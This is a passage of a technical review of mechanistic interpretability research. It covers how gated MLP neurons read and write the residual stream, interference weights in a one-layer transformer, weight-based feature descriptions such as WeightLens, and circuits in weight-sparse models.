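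Even at equal perplexity, only intervening on the selected neurons caused large drops in accuracy on tests where the model must prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. In Llama, the extra errors were on words like determiners and auxiliaries, not on nouns or verbs.

Treating Swish as a ReLU therefore seems harmless for most neurons but badly wrong for a small minority. Kong and colleagues needed the distribution of gate values on real text to find that minority, so the angle between a neuron's vectors wouldn't identify it.

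### Neurons whose gate is usually closed

The dip also affects the conditional classes, which contain far more neurons than plain depletion. Take a conditional enrichment neuron whose input and output vectors both equal a direction $\mathbf{v}$, with the gate vector at right angles to them. For a gate value $g$ and an amount $t$ of $\mathbf{v}$ in the stream, it writes

$$\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,t\,\mathbf{v}.$$

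The neuron strengthens $\mathbf{v}$ when the gate is positive and weakens it when the gate is negative. Suppose the gate is 1 on 10% of tokens and -1 on the rest. The factor $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ is 0.73 on the 10% and -0.27 on the 90%, which averages to -0.17. The neuron is an enrichment neuron by its weights and behaves like one on its strongest activations, but on average it depletes $\mathbf{v}$.

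This may be common. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's input-output cosine and how often its gate is positive. Their published code computes this correlation for one middle layer. The neurons that look most like enrichment therefore tend to be the ones whose gates are most often negative. How much this matters depends on how negative the gates are, because Swish is almost zero for inputs well below the dip.

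Gurnee and colleagues had already found a related pattern in ungated models by computing the input-output cosine for neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia. According to the summary in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026), most of the neurons that fired very often had output vectors nearly opposite to their input vectors, and the earlier paper did not explain why. So in both gated and ungated models, the angle between a neuron's weights gives some indication of how often it is active, without running the model. One possible reason is that a neuron that is nearly always active and writes against what it reads keeps one direction of the stream from growing too large, but nobody seems to have tested this.

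Oh and colleagues allow for the gate's usual state by replacing the input vector with an "effective reader", the average direction in which a small change to the stream raises the neuron's activation on real text. In the ungated models they trained, with 124 and 405 million parameters, the weights and the effective reader gave the same sign for 96 to 99% of neurons. In the gated OLMo-1B, the two disagree in the first layers, where the weights suggest amplification and the effective readers suggest the opposite sign. The cosine-based scheme reports many conditional enrichment neurons in these layers.

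The two approaches also give different results for OLMo-1B's last layer, where the median cosine is negative but Oh and colleagues find amplification. These results may be compatible, because the median describes the whole layer and the amplification result concerns only the 16 neurons with the strongest match between reader and writer.

### Double checking

A cosine near zero is as hard to interpret as a large one. Gerstner and Schütze found that a gated neuron's gate and input vectors often detect the same thing in two different ways, and they call this double checking. The two vectors are nearly at right angles in most gated neurons, so the cosine alone would suggest that they detect unrelated things.

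The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so if (1, 1) represents a concept, both vectors detect it. A neuron that used (1, 0) for both its gate and its linear input would activate strongly whenever the first coordinate was large and positive. If it used (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other, a strong positive activation would also require the second coordinate to be positive, which rules out half of those cases. Using two different vectors therefore makes the detector more precise, which may be why conditional neurons are so much more common than unconditional ones.

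Neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B, for example, counts as an orthogonal output neuron because its input and output vectors have a cosine of 0.07, but its gate, input and output vectors all relate to words for places. The tokens closest to the gate vector include "here" and "therein", and those closest to the input vector include "here" and "in", although these two vectors have a cosine of only -0.03. The neuron promotes "there", and its strongest activation occurs in the phrase "here or there".

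Another orthogonal output neuron, 4101 in layer 29, reads "YouTube" with both vectors. Its output vector lowers "YouTube" and promotes related words such as "views" and "channels". A depletion neuron would also lower "YouTube", but this neuron's output vector mostly points in other directions, which keeps its cosines below the cutoff.

Two unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would also be nearly orthogonal, so a cosine near zero between the gate and input vectors can't distinguish a double-checking neuron from one that combines two separate conditions. Telling them apart requires comparing both vectors with something else, such as the token vectors, or looking at the texts that activate the neuron.

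### Is the match between reading and writing learned?

Trained vectors can share common directions, so randomly re-pairing a layer's input and output vectors gives a stricter comparison than using random vectors. Oh and colleagues did this 999 times per model for ungated models of 29, 124 and 405 million parameters.

Their measure uses the matrix $J$ that describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in the stream. They score how closely it matches its own transpose:

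$$C = \frac{\langle J, J^{\top}\rangle}{\lVert J\rVert^2}.$$

For a single neuron, $C$ is the squared cosine between what it reads and what it writes. It is 1 for perfect enrichment and for perfect depletion, and 0 for an orthogonal output. Every trained model scored higher than all of its shuffled versions, while the untrained models scored about the same as theirs, so the match between reading and writing is learned. But in the middle layers, only about a third of the match came from individual neurons writing along the direction they read. The rest came from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes, which a classification of single neurons can't detect.

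Training also partly restores the match after the output vectors are shuffled. When Oh and colleagues shuffled them partway through training and then continued, each output vector turned back towards the one its neuron would have had without the shuffle. If the shuffle came early enough, the loss recovered fully, although the output vectors reached a cosine of only around 0.5 with their unshuffled counterparts. So a model can work equally well with a different set of matches, and a neuron's exact angle depends partly on chance during training.

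The direction of the match differs from that in gated models. In the 405-million-parameter models, 83% of neurons write against what they read, compared with half before training. Neurons that amplify are rare in the first half of the ungated networks and make up a quarter to a half of neurons in the later layers. Gated models show roughly the opposite order, with enrichment early and depletion late. Gerstner and Schütze noticed the same contrast with GPT-2, where depletion neurons appear mostly in the earlier layers. The role assigned to a class in one architecture may therefore not apply in another.

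Oh and colleagues also traced the effect of every neuron in the largest models. For about seven in ten, the output opposes what the neuron read, later layers read that output, and the logits barely change. Only one in twelve changed the logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest, and most of those were in the last quarter of the network. Reversing the output vectors of the opposed neurons shifted the predictions towards common tokens, so the sign affects what the model predicts. Oh and colleagues leave open why training favours neurons whose output opposes their input. They also mention a 2026 successor to the six classes by Gerstner and co-workers, which sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening types and compares them with mismatched pairs.

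### Bilinear layers

Since the dip in Swish causes several of these problems, one remedy is to remove Swish. A bilinear layer keeps the gate but applies no nonlinear function to it, so each neuron writes

$$(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}.$$

The textbook depletion neuron would then write $-t^2\mathbf{u}$, which is $-4\mathbf{u}$ whether the stream contains $2\mathbf{u}$ or $-2\mathbf{u}$. The neuron still reinforces negative amounts, and more strongly than before, but the formula is now simple enough to use for a whole layer.

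For a double-checking neuron whose gate and input vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are orthogonal and have length 1,

$$(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{x}) = \tfrac12(\mathbf{e}_+\cdot\mathbf{x})^2 - \tfrac12(\mathbf{e}_-\cdot\mathbf{x})^2, \qquad \mathbf{e}_\pm = \frac{\mathbf{a}\pm\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt2}.$$

The direction $\mathbf{e}_+$ is the concept that both vectors detect, and it can be computed directly from the weights. The same approach works for many neurons at once, because the layer's total effect along any output direction is a sum of squares like these, one for each eigenvector of a matrix built from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this to toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They found interpretable structure in which a few eigenvectors accounted for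 most of the layer's effect, and report that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), obtained more interpretable features with weight decay and with noise added during training.

Because the squares remove signs, a bilinear neuron responds identically to $\mathbf{x}$ and $-\mathbf{x}$. The weights determine its response to every possible input, but they can't show whether "again" or "minus again" occurs in real text. The method also requires bilinear layers, so it doesn't apply exactly to existing Llama, OLMo or Gemma models.

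*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) uses a gating step to select a tiny fraction of a very large number of neurons. The selected neurons apply no nonlinear function of their own, so once the gating values are known, the layer is linear and its weight-input products add up exactly to its output. Which neurons the gate selects still depends on the input.

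## Large weights that do nothing in a one-layer language model

Even when a neuron's weight-input products add up exactly, some of its large weights may never affect the model's predictions. A weight has an effect only when its input is active, and even then other inputs may outweigh it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer small enough that they could compute all its virtual weights and test thousands of them individually.

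### More features than dimensions

A space with 256 dimensions can have at most 256 directions at right angles to each other. Language models appear to represent far more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from any given piece of text, so overlapping features rarely interfere with each other.

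Suppose a small network has to copy four features from its input to its output, but can pass only two numbers between them. It can give the features the directions (1, 0), (-1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, -1). If these are the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{W}$, the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x})$, and its virtual weights are

$$\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

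The weights of 1 copy the features. The weights of -1 are just as large, but they connect unrelated features. When feature 1 occurs alone, a weight of -1 pushes output 2 down to -1. The ReLU turns this into 0, the correct value, so the weight has no effect. If features 1 and 2 occur together, they cancel, and the network outputs 0 for both instead of 1.

Turner and colleagues call a connection like this an interference weight. They define it as a virtual weight between interpretable components that passes through the low-dimensional residual stream and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

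Finding the right features doesn't get rid of interference weights. If the features at both ends of a connection overlap, the weights between them can't vary independently. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this weight superposition. A model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has about 16.8 million virtual weights from the current token to the next-token logits. If its residual stream has 256 dimensions, the entries of its embedding and unembedding matrices, only about 2.1 million numbers, determine all of these weights.

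*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks in which overlap between features can help, because features that tend to occur together reinforce each other's signals. Whether a weight counts as an interference weight therefore depends on its effect on the predictions, not just on overlapping directions.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this can happen without superposition, although superposition is a common explanation for it. For example, two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, -1) are at right angles, but a neuron that reads only the first coordinate responds to both.

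### A toy model with a known circuit

To tell interference from intended connections, one needs to know what was intended. Olah and colleagues therefore trained small networks to imitate a circuit they had chosen:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}).$$

The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ connects 128 input features to 128 outputs, and every entry of $\mathbf{v}$ is -0.1. The features form eight blocks of 16, with connections only inside the blocks and only between about one pair in ten. The network has to squeeze the input through 16 dimensions:

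$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

The virtual weights are the entries of $\mathbf{U} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$. There are 16,384 of them, but the intended circuit has only about 205 connections. In the trained network, the intended and unintended weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

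Comparing two networks trained from different random starting points may be another way to find interference. Olah and colleagues did this with a simpler version, which copies 100 features through 20 dimensions. The intended weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the intended weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still differed.

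The note discusses two definitions of interference. One compares each virtual weight with the ideal weight and treats the difference as interference. The other, which Turner and colleagues adopted, asks how much the loss rises when a weight is ablated:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{with } U_{ij}).$$

Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if $\Delta L$ exceeded 0.0001. Measuring $\Delta L$ for every weight is easy in a toy model but infeasible in a large one, where ten million features would give 100 trillion pairs to test.

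### Correcting weights with activation statistics

A cheaper approach is to check whether the two ends of a connection are ever active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, Anthropic researchers had found that many virtual weights connect features that are never active together across millions of tokens of text. Two scores use this information. For a virtual weight $V$ from a source with activation $x$ to a target with activation $y$, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

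$$\mathrm{ERA} = V\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[x\cdot\mathbf{1}(y>0)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(y>0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average weight-input product over a body of text, counting only tokens on which the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$\mathrm{TWERA} = V\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[xy]}{\mathbb{E}[y]}.$$

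Suppose a target is active with strength 1 on 20% of tokens. One source has a virtual weight of 3 but is never active on those tokens, so its ERA and TWERA are both zero. Another has a weight of only 0.5 but is active with strength 2 on half of those tokens, so its ERA is 0.1 and its TWERA is 0.5. TWERA is higher because it divides by the target's average activation, here 0.2, so the score isn't lower just because the target is rarely active.

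Neither score handles inhibition. If a source always switches its target off, the two are never active together, so both scores are zero however important the connection is. The scores also depend on the text used to calculate them. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that TWERA is sensitive to the choice of text because it often diverges substantially from the raw virtual weights.

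Olah and colleagues compared four scores on the 128-feature network: raw weight, ERA, TWERA, and how often source and target are active together. The results looked much more promising when they measured the selected weights' share of the total loss reduction instead of the number of real weights each score found. Many real weights contribute very little to that reduction, so missing them has little effect on the result. They describe these findings as very preliminary.

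In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the network, but could reproduce the original behaviour reliably only by freezing the matrix that compresses the input. They objected that testing weights one at a time ignores how they interact. Their method instead learns a score for every weight. At each step, it keeps a random number of the highest-scoring weights, suppresses the rest, and adjusts the scores to reduce the resulting loss.

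This method and a gradient-based one far outperformed all four earlier scores. Removing the weights that the learned scores ranked lowest brought the loss below that of the full network, which is partly expected because the method optimises the loss directly. But the gradient-based method was also the best at finding the connections of the intended circuit, which is a fairer test than the loss. ERA and TWERA are therefore useful for a first look at a model's connections but are not the best available scores, at least in this toy setting.

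### Expanding a small transformer into 331 million weights

A toy network trained to imitate a sparse circuit might produce more interference than a language model does. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a transformer on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. It has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters. It has no biases and no normalisation, so nothing is divided by a number that depends on the input, and the virtual weights are fixed products of matrices.

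Because the neurons are polysemantic, the researchers replaced them with the 4,096 features of a transcoder. They then multiplied out the matrices on every path between tokens, positions, features and logits. There are six kinds of connection. The counts below follow from the model's dimensions:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logits | 21.0 |
| Features to logits | 16.8 |
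| Current token or position to features | 21.0 |
| Attended tokens or positions to logits, by attention head | 83.9 |
| Attended tokens or positions to features, by attention head | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions to attention scores, by attention head | 104.9 |

This makes 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters. With the transcoder's error added back, they reproduce the original model's output exactly.

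The results are still relevant to neurons even though they use transcoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that many transcoder features are single neurons, while others combine several. In one case study, on a prompt where a model predicts "red", some features' weights were close to combinations of several neurons' weights.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimate it as

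$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{a})\bigr].$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}$ lists the weight's contribution to each token's logit, and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance of those contributions under the predicted token probabilities $p$. A weight that adds the same amount to every logit changes no probabilities, and its variance is correctly zero. The score approximates the KL divergence between the output distributions with and without the weight, a standard measure of how much they differ. Like the model's loss, the score is measured in nats.

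For a weight that leads to the logit of a single token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ makes the score tiny if the model is already sure that token $j$ will or won't come next. Take two weights whose sources are active with strength 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.08, almost 18,000 times as much.

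To score a weight that leads to a feature, Turner and colleagues recalculate the feature's activation without that weight. This gives a weight credit for keeping a feature switched off, which ERA does not. They otherwise consider effectiveness quite similar to ERA and TWERA. The formula also resembles the curvature-based scores used to prune ordinary weights.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is ablated:

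$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\text{without } w) - L(\text{with } w)\bigr].$$

It is positive for weights that improve the predictions and negative for harmful ones. For a weight to a single logit, the change in loss at each position is

$$\log\bigl(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\bigr) + sw\cdot\mathbf{1}(j \text{ is the next token}).$$

If $w$ and $s$ are 1 and $p_j$ is 20%, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86 when token $j$ comes next and lowers it by 0.14 when it doesn't. The weight therefore lowers the average loss only if token $j$ comes next in more than about 13.5% of such contexts. If token $j$ never comes next, the second term is always zero and the first is negative, so any positive weight to that token raises the loss.

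Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether a weight is helpful overall. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens. They measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples, using a billion tokens for each sampled weight.

### "IN" and "utions"

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" from the training text, the model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN". Of the three paths to the logits, the direct path from the current token and position scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP block scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly highly.

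The virtual weights from "IN" to the logits are just as confusing. The largest one promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. By the formula above, this positive weight can only make predictions worse, but the effect is small because the other paths make "utions" so unlikely that its logit hardly matters. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

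Sorting the same weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. The others near the top are also continuations in capital letters that make phonetic sense after "IN". Sorting by helpfulness gives a similar list.

The raw weights vary much less than their effects. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the maximum. A list of the largest weights is therefore very little help in finding the connections that matter.

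This is the most convincing example in the study. It involves only tokens and logits, so readers can see that the weight makes no sense without trusting the transcoder's features.

### A Chinese-text feature and a French one

In other cases, a feature can be labelled correctly from its largest output weights. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, while its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". These large weights are quite helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

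The same procedure fails for a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some of the feature's most harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

A researcher can't tell from the sizes of the weights alone which of the two cases applies. They might become suspicious of the French feature because its largest weights don't fit the text that activates it, but finding that text requires running the model.

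### A newline feature and its position weights

In the last example, a feature is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in repeated declarations in programming languages such as Java and C#. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. The weight from the newline token is one of many weak positive ones, although one would expect it to be large. Someone who read the weights in order of size might conclude that the feature tracks position.

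But the position weights barely affect when the feature is active. Information about position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. When Turner and colleagues plotted one against the other, the fitted line had a slope of -0.993, so a rise in one comes with an almost equal fall in the other. The sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the feature's activation threshold, so it acts like a small bias.

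The weights from the current token that have the most effect are those from the newline and from whitespace tokens such as runs of spaces. On both newlines and whitespace, attention picks up earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");", which push the feature to activate. The whitespace weights are negative, so they hold it back there.

As an invented example, suppose the feature needs an input of 2 to become active, and attention supplies 3 on both newline and whitespace tokens. If the direct weight is 0.1 for the newline and -2 for a whitespace token, the total inputs are 3.1 and 1, so the feature is active only on the newline. The newline's direct weight can be tiny because attention already supplies enough input to activate the feature.

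The raw weights contained part of this answer, since the whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights. It would be a mistake to look only at the largest positive weights and at only one path. If two weight-input products always offset each other, neither explains when the feature becomes active. Suppressor variables mislead in a similar way.

### Size, effectiveness and loss across the whole model

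To see whether the examples are typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six kinds of connection, chosen so that very effective weights were well represented. Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of raw sizes. Effectiveness sorted them better:

| Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Low | close to zero |
| Moderate | helpful and harmful weights mixed |
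| Highest | helpful only |

For every kind of connection, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one. With raw size, a comparable gap appeared for only some kinds of connection. This makes sense because training to reduce the loss strongly corrects a harmful weight that greatly affects the predictions, but does little to correct one whose effect barely reaches the output.

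The researchers then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring. The complete model's loss is about 3.38 nats.

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.011 nats increases perplexity by about 1%, and a rise of 0.070 by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level of pruning. Effectiveness was clearly better for every kind of connection except the negative weights from features to logits.

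So most of the virtual weights do almost nothing, including some large ones. But the remaining 30% are still about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1% of all the virtual weights, roughly the original parameter count, the predictions became much worse.

A better score might allow more pruning, so Turner and colleagues also estimated how many weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and about 13% had no effect. Random error alone would make about half of all useless weights look slightly helpful, so they also counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and still found that tens of percent were helpful. The expanded model would thus contain tens of millions of helpful weights, too many for anyone to read.

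Most of these weights contribute very little. The helpful weights in the sample together reduced the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it, and the top 2.43% of the sample accounted for 90% of that reduction. Keeping 99% of the reduction would take 13.6% of the weights. These figures are rough, since the sample contains only about one in 43,000 weights and could easily miss a few that matter a lot. They also assume that the effects of separate weights add up, which is only approximately true when many are removed together.

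### Size and choice of units

The study covers one very small model with a single layer, so no later layer can amplify, cancel or reuse what a weight contributes. The model also lacks the normalisation found in nearly all language models. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, and more training could change the amount and structure of the interference, as happened in the toy model. Larger models could have more interference or less. The unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that interference occurs there too, but nobody has measured how those connections affect the loss.

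Neither score is practical for a large model. Effectiveness requires a matrix of statistics for every pair of components, and measuring helpfulness for connections that don't lead directly to the logits took a lot of compute even in this one-layer model. For larger models, Turner and colleagues recommend improving approximations that need little compute, like ERA and TWERA.

The number of helpful weights also depends on the units being connected. Suppose a model has learned that tokens that end a word tend to precede tokens that begin one. With 1,000 word-ending tokens and 2,000 word-beginning ones, this rule takes two million virtual weights between individual tokens, but only one connection between the two categories. All two million weights may be helpful, so no pruning score should remove them.

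Turner and colleagues think this is the main reason their model stayed dense. Their transcoder also has several polysemantic features, and the attention heads probably mix several functions. They suspect that no pruning score would do much better with these units, and that progress will come from finding better units. Researchers could also train a model with most of its weights fixed at zero, but it would be a different model from the one they set out to explain.

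A single virtual weight can be removed only in the expanded model. In the original transformer, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is the dot product of two vectors that also determine thousands of other virtual weights. Changing either vector to remove the connection would change those weights too.

### WeightLens and features that don't depend on context

Despite the findings on interference, it may still be possible to read features from their weights if the accidental connections can be discarded. Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed WeightLens to do this. It assumes that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is an outlier, much larger than the feature's other weights.

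For each transcoder feature, WeightLens compares the feature's input weights with all token embeddings and keeps the tokens that stand out. The cutoff is 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2 Small, and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. WeightLens then finds earlier features with unusually large weights to the feature and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model and keeps it only if the feature becomes active. An optional step adds the tokens that the feature's output weights promote, which the method can't check this way.

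The cutoff would probably exclude a weight like the one from "IN" to "utions". The weights from "IN" are roughly normally distributed, and the largest of 4,096 normally distributed numbers is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. With a larger vocabulary, a cutoff alone isn't enough. Even if none of the weights meant anything, one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would exceed 4 standard deviations for every feature. The final step is therefore essential, so WeightLens doesn't rely entirely on weights, though it needs neither a body of text nor a language model to write the descriptions.

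The table shows how many features received a description that passed the check:

| Model | Features described |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% |

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the weight-based descriptions with descriptions based on the texts that activate each feature most, using about 250 features per layer. A language model wrote new texts from each description. Texts written from the weight-based descriptions activated the feature as well as or better than the others. The activation-based descriptions scored better on purity, which measures whether the feature is active mainly on text that fits the description. This suggests that many weight-based descriptions are correct but leave out situations in which the feature responds to context.

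WeightLens tests each token without context, so it can't find a feature like the newline one, which requires both a newline and earlier tokens typical of code. Such features are most common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. In layer 12 of Gemma, very few features received a description, and most responded to highly specific patterns. Descriptions were more common again in later layers, where a feature might respond to "apologize" and promote "for". Activation-based descriptions also tended to be poor for the features WeightLens couldn't describe.

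WeightLens keeps only tokens that activate a feature without context, so its success with context-free features is partly a result of its design. The comparison with activation-based descriptions is stronger evidence, because WeightLens's descriptions could have been worse.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) provides similar evidence from output weights. It looked for autoencoder features whose weights favour a coherent group of tokens, judged by spelling, similarity of embeddings and how concentrated the effect is. On average, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed. That share depends heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer for each measure.

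The researchers then ablated 100 features per layer that had passed the test in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the text that activated it most. In 88 to 100% of cases, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than ablating a feature of similar strength that had failed the test. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the features that had failed. Some difference was likely, because the researchers had used the weights to choose the token. But later layers could have cancelled the effect, and evidently did not.

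In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, Liu and Deng's results depended on which weights they examined. Using the output weights, they identified almost no features in the first layers but more than half in the last. Using the input weights, they identified many features in the first layers but almost none after the first third of the model. A feature that looks meaningless in one set of weights may therefore have a clear token-level meaning in the other.

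## Roles assigned by ablation and attribution

Liu and Deng first read a feature's role from its weights and then confirmed it by ablation. Researchers can also start by removing a component, or using gradients to estimate the effect of removing it, and then name its role after whatever changes. The measured effects include what later layers do with a neuron's output and don't depend on how the neuron is scaled, but they vary with the text, the value used to replace the output, and how the rest of the network reacts.

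### Training with very few weights

Effects are easiest to interpret when each neuron has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models on Python code. They started with a dense model and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Repeating this magnitude pruning throughout training lets the remaining weights adapt to the deletions.

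The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quote to close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other units, that still performs the task when all other units are held at their average values. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss.

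The circuit for closing strings uses nine weights. One neuron detects opening quotes of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote, then copies the quote's type to the end of the string, which makes the matching quote more likely there. Ablating a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

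Another circuit decides whether a list is nested by averaging an open-bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that, in new inputs, a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than ablation alone, because it tests the explanation on a model with nothing ablated.

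Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, so this method is not a practical way to understand the largest models.

### Small circuits can be unfaithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the full model computes its answers differently from the circuits.

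Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model must continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Nothing in training would have taught the full model the nonsense rule, so choosing which nodes to delete must have created much of the behaviour.

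Some nodes also changed roles. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. A label based on its role in the circuit would therefore misdescribe what it does in the full model.

A third test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. This shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

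Drori blames the pruning algorithm rather than sparse training. Drori's experiments replaced deleted activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ablation with averages is an imperfect test.

A commenter on Drori's post pointed out that deleting many nodes at once can mislead. If one node adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing. The algorithm can therefore leave both out of the circuit, although removing either one alone would have a large effect. The commenter recommended ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, because a circuit that relies on such cancellations would then fail.

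### Describing when one weight matters

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests individual weights instead of circuits. The researchers set one weight to zero and record how much the model's predictions change at each token in a large body of text. They give the tokens with the largest changes to a language model, which proposes up to 100 short descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description is a small Python function that returns true or false for a token and can use up to eight tokens on either side.

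To score a description, they ablate the weight everywhere except on the tokens that fit. If $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{ablated}}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where the description $f$ is true, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{full}}}.$$

A description passes if restoring the weight only on the tokens it covers recovers at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight only on the other tokens recovers at most 25%, and the description covers no more than half of all tokens. A description that picked 40% of tokens at random would recover about 40% of the effect, so a random description would normally fail.

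Restoring one weight in the Python model on only the tokens "import" and "from" recovers 100% of its effect, and restoring it on all other tokens recovers 0%. If a weight's effects on different tokens are independent, the two recoveries add up to 100%, so the second result follows from the first. In the examples the researchers give, the sum is usually close to 100%.

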